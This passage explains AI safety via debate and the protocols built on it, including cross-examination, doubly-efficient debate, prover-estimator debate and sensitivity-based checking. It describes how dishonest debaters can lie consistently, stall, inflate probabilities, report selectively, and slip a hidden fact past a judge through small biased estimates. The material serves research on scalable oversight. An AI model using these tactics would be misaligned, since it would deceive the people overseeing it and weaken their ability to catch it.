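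*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* explains that in results like this, the judge has a strategy under which any optimal model gives the right answer, but the judge may be unable to verify it. Without the assumption of optimal play, debate reaches only NP. In the comments, one reader argued that nobody can build a machine that plays these optimal strategies, so the proofs don't establish that the systems developers train will be safe. Another replied that the complexity classes are only an analogy, since people can't multiply a trillion numbers even though that counts as an easy problem, and that it is still useful to know what perfect play would achieve. The theory is useful in that way, but a judge deciding whether to accept an unrefuted claim needs to know what this particular opponent could have refuted, and the theorem assumes that the opponent could have refuted anything false.

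### Catching a debater whose answers change

The prime-counting debate works because the judge can read every claim in full. Barnes and colleagues considered computations whose intermediate states are too large for the judge to read in full. Suppose Alice claims that a computation with 2ⁿ steps ends in a certain state, and each state is longer than the whole debate. She can describe the states only loosely, and Bob can ask about only a few of their details.

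After Alice's first split, Bob can still find the error. One exact middle state follows from the start of the computation, and a different one would lead to Alice's false ending. Bob asks about a detail on which the two states differ, and from her answer he knows which half to attack. But a few splits later, the beginning and end of the disputed stretch are vague too. Huge numbers of middle states may fit some reading of the beginning, and equally some reading of the end, even if none fits both. Alice can choose whichever reading helps her, and Bob can't locate the error with any manageable number of questions.

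Cross-examination, in which Bob questions copies of Alice that haven't seen the rest of the debate, leaves her two options:

- **She keeps to fixed answers.** Her copies' usual answers then describe one complete computation. Since it ends in the wrong state, it must contain a wrong step, and Bob can narrow the debate down to that step as if she had written everything out.
- **She changes an answer when Bob gets close.** Bob then asks her copies about the same detail and shows the judge that their answer conflicts with hers. If each copy gives the conflicting answer at least half of the time, ten copies will produce it at least once with a probability of about 99.9% or more.

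With this rule, debate can decide every problem in NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions are exponentially long and take exponential time to check. The judge can rule against Alice for a contradiction without knowing which of her answers was true, because an honest debater describes one real computation and never has to change an answer. This is the strongest case for consistency attacks in the theory of debate, but it requires an honest debater that makes no mistakes.

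It also requires Bob to know how Alice's copies will answer, which Barnes and colleagues justify by assuming that the debaters are copies of each other and so know the same things. But under this assumption, each debater needs to be unpredictable to its opponent and predictable to its own copies, although all of them are the same system. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, where teammates lose if they choose different moves and can't coordinate in secret. They think the game has no equilibrium, in which case training might never settle on the honest strategy.

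### Checking one step of a long computation

Both results give the debaters unlimited computing power, which no AI system has. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, removed this assumption for a narrower set of problems. Their simplest protocol with cross-examination has three steps:

1. Alice writes out every step of a computation that supports her answer.
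2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong, along with the earlier steps it depends on.
3. The judge reads only those steps and checks whether the disputed one follows. If it does, Alice wins, and if it doesn't, Bob wins.

If Alice's answer is wrong, her record must contain at least one bad step, and Bob can find it by running the computation himself, which takes him about as long as it would take an honest Alice. The honest side wins even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power. The judge may have to consult human judgment about the disputed step, but the number of consultations stays the same however long the computation is.

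In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) counted how many bits the judge has to read. In their version, Alice writes down the output of every gate in a logic circuit, and Bob points to one gate. The judge reads Bob's choice, that gate's output and its two inputs. For a circuit with about a million gates, this comes to 23 bits, of which 20 identify the gate.

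If the disputed step is logic or arithmetic, Bob can make a consistency attack by showing that it conflicts with other lines Alice wrote. If the step reports a human judgment or an observation, his objection is a truth attack, and the judge has to look outside her record to check it. In both cases, a bad step proves only that her record is not a correct computation. Alice loses even though her answer could still be right. This doesn't affect the theorem, because an honest Alice makes no mistakes in it, but an actual honest system might make some.

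People also disagree with each other, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues built a version for uncertain judgments. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn, and asks Alice to review the published studies, leaving out any with a clear methodological flaw. Alice leaves out one study and estimates that 75% of people would say it has such a flaw. If Bob objects, the judge asks human raters. Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%. She can therefore lose for overestimating that share even when most raters agree that the study is flawed.

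This version is still far from practical. The number of ratings the judge needs depends on how much small errors in the individual judgments can change the final answer. If an error of one percentage point in the judgments can move the final probability by at most one point, the published protocol has the judge collect about 20 million ratings to settle one objection. It needs that many because it checks Alice's estimate to within about a sixth of a percentage point. The number doesn't grow with the length of the computation, which was the purpose of the theorem. A less cautious design might need far fewer ratings.

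After training, developers would accept Alice's answer unless Bob objected. This default puts the burden on Bob, which is reasonable here because he can redo everything Alice did. The protocol also needs a record that a person could in principle have checked in full, and debaters that predict human judgments very accurately. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when the human judgments are sometimes wrong. Li and colleagues note that a later protocol, prover-estimator debate, handles a broader class of problems.

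### Honest answers with another purpose

A protocol can make the right answer win and still leave a debater free to pursue other aims. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The debater arguing that it is unsafe may be right, but may also want the judge to think that neglected maintenance caused the damage. It can pick evidence that proves the bridge is unsafe and also hints at neglect, although nobody asked about the cause.

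Something similar could happen in the software debate. When an update has several real faults, the critic could always choose to show the ones in a particular team's code. Every verdict would be correct, but the supervisor would gradually form an unfair opinion of that team. Neither a consistency attack nor a truth attack could expose the critic, because the critic would have said nothing contradictory or false.

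Holland and colleagues proved a version of this for the protocol with uncertain judgments. Honest estimates contain some random error, so the protocol has to tolerate small inaccuracies. A debater can use this tolerance to convey a hidden yes-or-no fact by shifting all its estimates slightly up for one answer or down for the other. If the shift is small enough, the debater's chance of winning changes by no more than about a percentage point. The information conveyed grows at least in proportion to the number of rounds and to the square of the shift, until the debater has conveyed the whole fact.

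With the setting that required 20 million ratings, the shift must stay below about 0.04 percentage points, so conveying one yes-or-no fact would take on the order of millions of rounds. Debates in ordinary language probably let a debater convey much more, since the debater can choose among true statements that differ greatly in what they suggest. But Holland and colleagues measured only how much information a debater could convey, not whether a judge would notice it or act on it.

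They also propose letting the opponent object to an average over many recent rounds. Random errors in both directions mostly cancel out in the average, while a steady bias remains. By averaging over 100 rounds, the opponent can detect a bias a tenth as large. With this check, a debater that reports honestly and has the right answer still wins at least 60% of the time, while one whose steady bias is large enough to detect wins less than 1% of the time. The check gives the judge more work, and it would not catch a critic that mentions only real faults but is selective about which ones.

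### When the truth takes too long to prove

In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) model a debate in which each side can reveal only a limited number of facts before the judge runs out of patience. They assume that debaters never lie, because the opponent could point out a lie and the judge could check and punish it. Any wrong verdict therefore results from which facts the debaters chose to reveal and how much time they had.

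If each debater can reveal *N* facts and the answer depends on at most *N*, the honest debater wins by revealing everything relevant. If the answer depends on even one more fact, in the worst case the debate fails completely. Kovařík and Carey describe three kinds of question on which this happens.

Some questions are unfair to one side. Suppose an update is safe only if it passes ten tests, and the judge initially gives it a 50% chance of passing each one. The proposer has time to show nine passes, and the critic spends its turns on irrelevant facts. The judge ends up giving the update a 50% chance of being safe. If the proposer had time for only five tests, the probability would be 1 in 32, or about 3%, even though every test passed.

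The judge in this model considers the facts without asking why each debater revealed them. If the critic has seen all ten results and the judge knows it, the critic's silence is good evidence that the remaining tests passed. So counting a failed refutation as proof can let the judge accept a true claim that is too long to prove directly.

Other questions, such as whether the number of failed tests is odd or even, are unstable because each new fact can reverse the answer. If the judge expects few failures, it will be confident after each one that no more are coming and change its mind each time another appears, so whoever speaks last wins. Kovařík and Carey suggest using this dependence on speaking order as a warning sign. If reversing the order changes the result much, the debate is probably not tracking the truth. A designer can run this test without knowing the right answer.

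The third problem is distraction. A critic might point out that the update uses a payment library with a known security hole, and the proposer would have to use a turn to show that the update includes the fix. A dishonest critic could keep raising such objections until the debate ended, and some might take several turns to answer even though the critic could raise each in one.

Debate works better when the arguments are independent pieces of evidence, like different people's answers to a survey. Each argument then shifts the judge's log odds by a fixed amount. Both sides use their strongest arguments, the order of speaking no longer matters, and the remaining error depends on the difference in strength between the two sides' unused evidence. If the debaters present their best arguments first, the judge can also stop early. For example, if a debater needs six more units of evidence but has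 four turns left and just made an argument worth one unit, the remaining turns can add at most four units, so the debater can't catch up.

Kovařík and Carey didn't include commitments in this model, but they expect commitments to be critical to debate's success. They think having to stay consistent should usually favor the debater who describes the world as it is, but they didn't prove this.

### Rewards for lies, silence and objections

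What debaters learn in training depends on what the judge rewards. Under one simple rule, a debater caught making a false claim loses the whole debate. This rule fits the theorems, where honest debaters never make mistakes, but it is harsh on honest debaters when arguments are long. If an honest debater makes 30 claims and each has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, there is a 26% chance that at least one is wrong. The rule also encourages debaters to say as little as possible. In the prime-counting debate, Alice would be safest if she stated her total and refused to split it, since every further count would give Bob something to attack. The judge therefore also needs to rule against debaters who won't support a claim when challenged.

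A judge could instead choose whichever answer seems more likely, without penalizing lies themselves. A debater would then gain from exposing a lie only if doing so changed the judge's mind about the answer. This rule is good for reaching a verdict but poor for training, because neither debater is reliable early on and the judge has little reason to believe Alice's half-counts or Bob's complaints about them. Neither debater would therefore gain much by arguing in the way the theorems require.

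Under another rule, a statement stands until someone refutes it, and a refutation stands until someone refutes that. One objection, raised on an online AI safety forum, is that this rewards having the last word, because nobody can answer the final statement. Barnes and colleagues limited this problem by telling judges to draw conclusions from the lack of an objection only if the debate could have continued for at least another round. More generally, an unchallenged claim deserves more trust the more time the opponent had left to challenge it, and no extra trust if there was no time left.

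Letting debaters object without limit or penalty causes different problems. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could keep steering the debate back to the same question, so that it never reached a point the judge could decide. They made debaters give up a small part of their score to choose the topic of the next round. If neither debater is willing, the debate ends. If only one is willing, that debater chooses, and if both are, one is picked at random to choose.

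A judge could also penalize only the objections that fail. If a successful objection earns 4 points and a failed one loses 1, a critic breaks even at a 20% chance of success, because 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1. The critic would gain nothing by raising problems it knows the proposer can answer, so it would have less reason to stall. But an honest critic facing an obfuscated argument has almost no chance of picking out the false claim, so it would stay silent, and a judge who took that silence as agreement would accept a false answer. Penalizing failed objections therefore makes sense only when an honest critic can usually locate the flaw.

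### Scoring claims about probability

Training debaters to win would also teach them to exaggerate when the honest answer is uncertain. In an example from Barnes and Christiano, an honest debater says a claim has a 98% chance of being true, while a dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge later finds out whether the claim is true and favors whoever was closer, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time.

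Their remedy is a proper scoring rule, which gives debaters their best expected score when they report what they believe. One such rule scores a debater by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true outcome. With base-2 logarithms, the difference between the two debaters' scores is as follows.

| What the judge finds | How often | Who scores better | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim is true | 98% | The dishonest debater | log₂(0.9999 / 0.98) ≈ 0.029 |
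| The claim is false | 2% | The honest debater | log₂(0.02 / 0.0001) ≈ 7.64 |

On average, the honest debater leads by 0.02 × 7.64 − 0.98 × 0.029, or about 0.12 points per claim. Over 100 such claims, the dishonest debater would typically score better on 98 but finish about 12 points behind. Developers therefore have to train the debaters to maximize their average score rather than the number of claims on which they do better.

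Suppose an honest debater knows that its opponent's claims A and B can't both be true but has no idea which is false. If it gives each a 50% chance, a judge who treats them as independent will think there is a 25% chance that both are true. Barnes and Christiano instead have the debater judge B on the assumption that the opponent is right about A. The honest debater then gives A a 50% chance, and gives B no chance if A is true. This lets it point out the conflict without having to say which claim is wrong.

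However, scoring can't replace checking. A judge that never finds out whether the claim is true can score the debaters only against its own opinion, so they will learn to predict that opinion.

### A worked example of what one contradiction is worth

Suppose a judge thinks a debater is equally likely to be honest or dishonest, and opponents expose a contradiction in 10% of debates with an honest debater and 40% of debates with a dishonest one. These rates are invented. Bayes' rule multiplies the judge's starting odds of dishonesty by the ratio of the two rates, so one contradiction moves the odds from even to 4 to 1, an 80% chance that the debater is dishonest.

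Now suppose that opponents show a claim to be false in 2% of debates with an honest debater and in 40% of debates with a dishonest one. The odds that the debater is dishonest become 20 to 1, a probability of about 95%. Both attacks expose the same share of dishonest debaters, so the falsehood is stronger evidence only because honest debaters are seldom caught in one. If honest debaters often misread their sources, a falsehood might be no stronger evidence than a contradiction.

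How much an attack proves also depends on the starting odds. If 80% of debaters are honest, a contradiction raises the chance of dishonesty only to 50%, while a falsehood raises it to 83%. When both attacks concern the same lie, a judge who multiplies the two ratios counts the same evidence twice. A dishonest debater may still be defending the right answer.

Suppose the judge starts rewarding critics for any contradiction, however trivial, such as "all the tests" in one place and "nearly all the tests" in another. Suppose also that critics searching the transcripts find a trivial contradiction in half of all debates, whether or not the debater is honest, and independently of any serious one. The share of honest debaters with at least one contradiction then rises from 10% to 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%, and the share of dishonest debaters with at least one rises from 40% to 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 70%. If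 the judge treats all contradictions alike, finding one now raises the probability of dishonesty from 50% to only 56%.

Penalties become less fair as well. Suppose a lie earns a debater 1 point if the opponent shows nothing against it, and the judge deducts a penalty whenever the opponent does show something. Honest debaters don't earn the point but are sometimes penalized too. For serious contradictions, a dishonest debater expects to score 0.6 minus 0.4 times the penalty, and an honest one expects to lose 0.1 times the penalty. Honesty has the higher expected score once the penalty is above 2. The table gives the same calculation for each kind of attack.

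| What the judge penalizes | Honest debaters caught | Dishonest debaters caught | Chance of dishonesty after one | Penalty above which honesty pays | Average cost to an honest debater at that penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious contradictions | 10% | 40% | 80% | 2 points | 0.2 points |
| Any contradiction | 55% | 70% | 56% | 2 points | 1.1 points |
| Shown falsehoods | 2% | 40% | 95% | 1.6 points | 0.03 points |

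With these rates, penalizing statements shown to be false makes honesty the better strategy, and honest debaters lose about a sixth as many points as they would if serious contradictions were penalized instead. Penalizing every contradiction takes more than five times as many points from them as penalizing only the serious ones. A judge could still use small contradictions as a reason to ask questions, without deducting points for them.

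The rates would also change during training, because dishonest debaters would learn which mistakes lose them points. They can practice keeping a false story consistent. If they learned to contradict themselves in only 10% of debates, as honest debaters do here, the judge could no longer infer anything about honesty from a contradiction. They could also learn to avoid false claims that the opponent could disprove, but they would then have to defend a wrong answer without such claims. A judge can make that harder by requiring them to support their answers with specific claims.

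## Proofs about arguments too large to check

In the circuit debate that Brown-Cohen and colleagues analyzed, Bob wins by pointing to one bad gate. Against an obfuscated argument, he knows that some sub-claim is false but can't tell which. If he has to find the flaw, false arguments succeed, but if he can win just by claiming there is one, he can defeat every long honest argument.

Two newer protocols give Bob a task between these extremes. In one, he says how likely each sub-claim is to be true, and Alice has to find a mistake in his probabilities. In the other, he works out how much her argument depends on each sub-claim, then picks one at random to examine.

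### Making the prover find the mistake

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed the first of these, prover-estimator debate, in June 2025. The rules below follow the July 2026 version of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, which corrected an error in the original theorem.

1. Alice, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that the answer is yes.
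2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right. She then splits the question into sub-claims whose answers would settle it.
3. Bob gives a probability for every possible combination of answers to the sub-claims.
4. Alice picks one sub-claim, and steps 2 and 3 repeat for it.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, the judge decides whether the last sub-claim is true.

Suppose Alice defends a false answer with 1,024 sub-claims that must all be true. Exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He then gives each sub-claim a 1,023/1,024 probability of being true, but gives zero probability to all of them being true. He can state both without contradicting himself because he assigns probabilities to combinations of sub-claims.

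Alice now has to say which of Bob's numbers is wrong, and in which direction. If she picks a sub-claim and says his probability is too low, her average gain is zero. She will almost always be right, but she gains only 1/1,024 when the sub-claim is true and loses 1,023/1,024 when it is false. Alice has the burden of finding a mistake, and Bob wins if neither of them can find one.

### What each side earns

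Let *d* be the number of times Alice splits a claim, and let ρ be a number, at least 1, that limits how fragile her argument may be. Bob loses whatever Alice gains. She receives three kinds of payment:

- At the start, a computer draws "yes" or "no" at random using Bob's probability. Alice gets 1/ρ^(*d*+1) if the draw matches her answer.
- After each split, the computer draws answers to the sub-claims from Bob's probabilities and works out whether they make the current claim true (1) or false (0). It subtracts Bob's earlier probability for that claim. Alice gains the difference if she called his probability too low and loses it if she called it too high, and either way the computer divides the amount by ρ^*k*, where *k* counts down from *d* to 1.
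- At the end, the computer does the same with the judge's answer, without dividing.

The middle payments test whether Bob is consistent by comparing what he said about a claim with what he says about its parts, and the last payment tests whether he is right.

Suppose the question is whether most of 90 studies show that a drug works, and 60 of them do. Alice says yes and splits the question once, into one sub-claim per study. With ρ = 4, the three payments have weights of 1/16, 1/4 and 1. The table shows what she earns on average if Bob is honest, and if he starts by giving "yes" a probability of only 20%.

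| Payment to Alice | Bob is honest | Bob lies, then tells the truth about the studies | Bob lies about the studies too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/16 × 1 = 0.0625 | 1/16 × 0.2 = 0.0125 | 1/16 × 0.2 = 0.0125 |
| After the split | 0 | 1/4 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.2 | 1/4 × (0.2 − 0.2) = 0 |
| Judge's answer | 0 | 0 | 1 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.2 |
| Total | 0.0625 | 0.2125 | 0.2125 |

In the last column, Bob stays consistent by claiming an 80% chance that 15 of the 60 favorable studies, chosen at random, are wrong. Each favorable study then has a 20% chance of being wrong, so Alice can pick any of them and collect 0.2 when the judge confirms it. Lying saves Bob 0.05 at the start but loses him 0.2 later. The payments grow by a factor of ρ each round so that he can never gain by getting caught later.

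### Why the argument must be stable

The example works because Bob had to tell fairly large lies about the studies to support his lie about the drug. If the answer had depended on 1,024 true sub-claims, he could have used the same trick as before and said that exactly one was false. Each of his probabilities would then be off by only 1/1,024, and Alice would earn almost nothing for exposing any of them.

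The theorem therefore requires the honest argument to be stable. Suppose Bob's probability for each sub-claim is off by at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if his errors, however he combines them, make the main claim wrong with probability at most ρε. For the 60 favorable studies, ρ is 4. Bob has to make 15 of them wrong to overturn the majority. If he always does that and spreads the errors evenly, each study has a 15/60 chance of being wrong, so ε is 15/60 and ρε is 4 × 15/60 = 1.

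The first version of the theorem used a different definition, based on the probability of each sub-claim given the answers to the others. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found that this didn't work and replaced it with the one above.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* applies the idea to code review. Reviewers often can't find a bug by reading, but they can say where bugs are likely and request tests. So Alice should provide enough overlapping tests to show that the code probably works, even if Bob doubts any one of them. In the software debate, a proposer might support the claim that payments work with tests from several independent teams, so that one skipped or faulty test would not matter much.

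### What the theorem guarantees

If Alice can answer every sub-claim correctly and her argument is stable, she can earn an average of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) against any Bob, however powerful. If she sometimes answers wrongly, some Bob can limit her average to her accuracy times that amount, plus an error term that shrinks as he uses more computing power. In the drug example, an Alice who is always right can secure 0.0625, while one who is right 60% of the time can't count on more than about 0.0375. This limit holds even if her arguments are unstable or obfuscated, so instability doesn't help a dishonest Alice win. It can still make an honest Alice lose, because her guarantee requires a stable argument.

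The guarantee covers Alice's average over many questions and does not ensure that the judge will get any particular one right. It also depends on a Bob who may be hard to find. The computation he needs includes a factor of 2^(3*q), where *q* is the number of sub-claims in a split. With 10 sub-claims, that factor is about a billion. With 90, as in the drug example, it is about 10^81, so the general result is useful only when Alice splits each claim into a few sub-claims.

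Even then, the proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists. It constructs him by repeatedly correcting his probabilities wherever Alice could distinguish them from the truth, and nobody could carry out that procedure without already knowing the truth. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds such a Bob. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026), the only attempt so far, did not find one when it trained language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on reading-comprehension questions. The estimator's calibration did not reliably improve, the prover barely changed, and its sub-claims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. The models were small, the debates were shallow and none of the tests targeted obfuscated arguments, so this failure is weak evidence about how the protocol would work with stronger models.

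### How far this solves obfuscation

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) summarized the first version of the paper online in *Prover-Estimator Debate*. Beth Barnes, who had described obfuscated arguments in 2020, replied that the technical work was impressive but the paper's title was "a bit misleading". Barnes did not think the result should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscation is a problem.

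Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the debate safety case sketch, asked why. It seemed like real progress to him if obfuscated arguments could still make honest debaters lose but could no longer make dishonest ones win. Barnes answered that honest debaters losing had been the problem all along. A judge could always avoid accepting false obfuscated arguments by ignoring every argument that might be one. The hard part is doing this without also rejecting honest arguments with the same structure, and Barnes didn't think the new protocol solved the examples in the original post.

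Both are right about what the theorem does. To ignore suspicious arguments, somebody has to decide which ones are suspicious, and prover-estimator debate replaces that decision with a scoring rule that a developer could train on. But an honest Alice whose only argument is long and fragile does hardly better than before.

How much this matters depends on how often honest debaters have a stable argument, and nobody has measured that. Barnes suggested that the honest side in the physics debates might have used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. Brown-Cohen and Irving proved that, under the original definition of stability, enough independent evidence always yields a stable argument. They also asked whether a judge who sees three pieces of evidence could tell that they are independent. Pfau proposed testing debaters on questions such as "Does this textbook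 use theorem Y to prove theorem X?", where the debaters can see the book but the judge can't. A dishonest debater could present a correct proof that isn't the one in the book, so the honest debater would have to argue from what makes a proof natural. It is unclear what independent evidence for that would look like.

Another commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the theorem assumes both debaters have the same abilities, as two copies of one model would, and that Bob may need to see Alice's reasoning. If Alice were much stronger, she could make arguments Bob couldn't defend against.

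### Three tests for an argument

Chen, Li and Xun also worked with Brown-Cohen on a simpler protocol, which Li and colleagues published in 2026. Bob no longer estimates any probabilities of truth. Before the debate, everyone agrees on a rule for combining sub-claims, such as "a modeling assumption is justified if most correct published papers support it". Alice answers the main question, and the debate proceeds as follows:

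1. **Consistency.** Alice splits the current claim into sub-claims and says whether each is true. Under the agreed rule, her answers must add up to what she said about the current claim. If they don't, she loses.
2. **Sensitivity.** Bob calculates how easily a few wrong answers could overturn the result. If this number exceeds a limit ρ, Alice loses. Otherwise, Bob picks one sub-claim at random, and the first two tests repeat for it.
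3. **Truth.** After *d* rounds, the judge answers the sub-claim that remains. Alice wins if she gave the same answer.

Alice can easily pass the consistency test while lying, because she can support a false claim with other false claims. To pass with a wrong answer, she must make at least one false sub-claim, since correct sub-claims would add up to the right answer. The test therefore moves the lie closer to a question that the judge can answer, although it can't show which sub-claim is false.

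To win the sensitivity test, Bob only has to show that Alice's argument would fail if a very small part of it were wrong, because a random check would be unlikely to find that part. The test is neither an internal nor an external critique, since he doesn't have to show that anything Alice said is contradictory or false.

### Measuring how fragile an argument is

The number Bob calculates is called fractional block sensitivity. A sensitive block is a set of sub-claims that would overturn Alice's result if she were wrong about all of them and right about the rest. If 60 of 90 studies support a claim, any 15 of those 60 form a sensitive block, because if Alice is wrong about them, only 45 of the 90 support the claim, which is not a majority.

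Bob gives each sub-claim *i* a weight *t*ᵢ, which can't be negative. The weights in every sensitive block must add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest total he can achieve:

minimize Σ *t*ᵢ, subject to Σ *t*ᵢ ≥ 1 over the members of each sensitive block.

For the 90 studies, he can give each of the 60 favorable ones a weight of 1/15 and the other 30 a weight of 0. Every sensitive block contains at least 15 favorable studies, so its weights add up to at least 1. The total weight of all 90 studies is 60/15 = 4.

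To see that he can't do better, put weights on the blocks instead. The rule is now that the blocks containing any one sub-claim may have a combined weight of at most 1, and the aim is to make the total as large as possible:

maximize Σ *w*_B, subject to Σ *w*_B ≤ 1 over the blocks B that contain each sub-claim.

Spreading a total weight of 4 evenly over all sets of 15 favorable studies gives each study a weight of 4 × 15/60 = 1, so the second problem also allows a total of 4. No solution to the second problem can exceed any solution to the first, and since both reach 4, the sensitivity is 4. The second problem also links the measure to prover-estimator debate. The weight on a block corresponds to the chance that Bob says its members are all wrong, and an argument is ρ-stable exactly when its sensitivity is at most ρ.

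The same calculation gives very different results for other arguments. The last column shows how many sub-claims the judge would have to check to have a 99% chance of catching a false answer if Alice split her claims the same way three times.

| Alice's argument | Fewest errors that overturn it | Sensitivity | Checks needed with three splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 90 studies agree, and a majority is enough | 15 | 4 | 293 |
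| 50 of 99 studies agree, and a majority is enough | 1 | 50 | About 576,000 |
| All 90 steps of a proof are correct, and all must be | 1 | 90 | About 3.4 million |
| A proof fails because one particular step is wrong | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In general, a conjunction of *n* claims, which is true only if all of them are, has a sensitivity of *n*. A denial of a conjunction is far easier to check. If Alice says a proof fails at step 7, Bob only has to examine step 7. The measure therefore favors someone who can point to a specific flaw over someone who says there are none.

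### Why a false answer gets caught

Bob picks each sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight. Li and colleagues prove that if Alice's answer to the main question is wrong, she loses with probability at least ρ^(−*d*), whatever she does.

Suppose her answer to the current claim is wrong. If she fails the consistency or the sensitivity test, she loses immediately, so assume she passes both. Let *B* be the set of sub-claims she answered wrongly. Correct answers to all the sub-claims would produce the correct answer to the claim, so *B* isn't empty, and correcting everything in it would change the result from wrong to right. This makes *B* a sensitive block, so its weights add up to at least 1. Since she passed the sensitivity test, all the weights together add up to at most ρ. Bob's random choice therefore lands in *B* with probability at least 1/ρ.

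When it does, the next round begins with another wrong answer, and the same reasoning applies. After *d* rounds, the chance is at least (1/ρ)^*d* that Alice either has already lost or is defending a wrong answer in front of the judge, who then rules against her.

With ρ = 4 and three rounds, a single debate catches a false answer with probability at least 1/64. Alice's chance of surviving *m* debates with a false answer is therefore at most (63/64)^*m*. The judge answers one question per debate, so 293 judgments bring Alice's chance below 1%. If each split produced 90 sub-claims, checking every one at the bottom of the tree would take 90³ = 729,000 judgments.

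Bob never needs to know which sub-claims are false. This also removes the problem of Alice hiding a flaw she knows about, because she doesn't control the random choice. An honest Bob follows the same procedure against every Alice, while in prover-estimator debate his best probabilities depend on her strategy. The guarantee holds for each individual question, not just on average. An honest Alice always wins if she can answer every sub-claim correctly and her argument is below the limit.

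Li and colleagues' Bob is closer to an auditor than a debater. When the combining rule is explicit, an ordinary computer program could calculate the weights and make the random choice, though the calculation may be slow for complicated rules. A Bob who understands the subject is still useful because he can go straight to a sub-claim he knows is false.

### Why other protocols can't do much better

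Li and colleagues also prove that if every split in an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, any reliable protocol of this kind needs a number of checks proportional to ρ^*d*. To make the result as strong as possible, they treat an honest Bob and the judge as one checker who sees Alice's whole argument and can choose each question after hearing the previous answers.

Suppose Alice's claim is true and the checker asks at most *m* questions. The sensitivity of the whole tree is at least ρ^*d*, so however the checker spreads its questions, there is a sensitive block of bottom-level claims that it examines with probability at most *m*/ρ^*d*. Now suppose exactly those claims are false, which makes Alice's main claim false too. The checker sees the same thing in both cases unless it examines one of those claims, so it accepts the false claim almost as often as the true one.

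The checker needs at least 0.98 × ρ^*d* questions to be right 99% of the time in both cases. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, the minimum is 63, so the 293 judgments above are less than five times that.

This supports, within the model, the conclusion Barnes and Christiano reached in 2020 about which long arguments judges can trust. But the bound applies to the total checking done by Bob and the judge. If Bob can go through the whole argument himself, predicting what the judge would say about each part, the judge still needs to answer only one question, as in the debates where Alice writes out every step.

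The bound also assumes that Bob and the judge can learn about human judgments only by asking for them one at a time. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) drops that assumption and shows that a verifier can check even a fragile computation by looking up a single answer, if the answers come from a source with a simple algebraic structure. Li and colleagues doubt that anything similar could work for human judgment, since it would roughly mean reading the code that produces those judgments.

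Chen and colleagues' other main result concerns robust computations, whose output stays the same even if a small fraction of the answers change. They show that a verifier can check these by sampling answers from one AI system, without an opponent. In the drug example, if at least 15 of the 90 studies are false, checking one at random would find a false one with a probability of at least 1 in 6. Li and colleagues' Bob raises this to 1 in 4 by ignoring the 30 studies that Alice doesn't rely on. Their protocol also lets Alice build her argument as the debate proceeds, while Chen and colleagues' requires the whole computation to be fixed at the start. Still, if an argument is robust enough for these protocols, the opponent contributes much less than the early work on debate suggested.

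### Honest arguments that are too fragile

All these results exclude honest arguments that depend on every step. A designer could raise the limit ρ to include them, but the judge would then need as many checks as reading the whole argument would take. Alice can't avoid this by splitting her argument more finely. A proof with 1,024 steps has a sensitivity of 1,024 if she presents it all at once. If she groups the steps in fours, each split has a sensitivity of only 4, but she needs five levels of splits, and their sensitivities multiply to 4⁵, or 1,024.

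Li and colleagues consider the exclusion natural, because people should distrust an argument that relies on fuzzy human judgments and fails if any one of them is wrong. If a judge is 99% reliable on each of 1,024 independent steps, the chance that every judgment is correct is about 0.003%, but at 99.999% reliability per step it is about 99%. A long chain is therefore worth trusting only if its steps are close to certain, as they are in mathematics. For mathematical sub-claims, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests requiring proofs that a computer can check in the Lean language, and using debate only for the rest. Long mathematical proofs would then take the supervisor little effort to check.

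The harder cases are safety questions where a single hidden flaw is enough to cause harm. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of Robert Moses, an unelected New York official who gained enormous power by slipping a few key phrases into laws he drafted. The claim that a law contains no such phrase is a conjunction over all its clauses. The claim that a software update contains no deliberate back door is also a conjunction, because one malicious line would make it false. Overlapping tests make an argument about ordinary bugs more stable, but they may all miss a back door that opens only for one secret input. For claims like these, a sensible supervisor would either have every part checked or treat the claim as unproved.

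Some honest answers may have no suitable argument. Barnes mentions a model that has learned to translate a language without seeing translated examples. It may translate a sentence correctly but be unable to give a person a compact argument for the translation. Barnes and Christiano expected many important decisions to be like this.

A debate could admit some fragile arguments by testing whether Alice could have found a flaw if there had been one. In the debate about the factors of RSA-2048, for example, a dishonest Alice claims that certain ranges contain none, although she has no way of knowing. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes how Bob might show this. He secretly multiplies two large primes, so he knows the factors, and asks a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in some range. If the copy can't answer, Alice probably doesn't know the answers she claimed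 to know about RSA-2048 either.

The idea fails in general because Bob can't always create a problem that he alone can solve. It works for the puzzle of finding an input that a scrambling function turns into a given output, since Bob can choose the input first and compute the output. He can't use this method if the puzzle is to find an input whose output has some rare property. A commenter pointed out that the copy could say "I don't know". That would count against Alice only if Bob's problem were about as hard as hers, and the person who replied conceded that nobody knew how to state that condition in a useful form.

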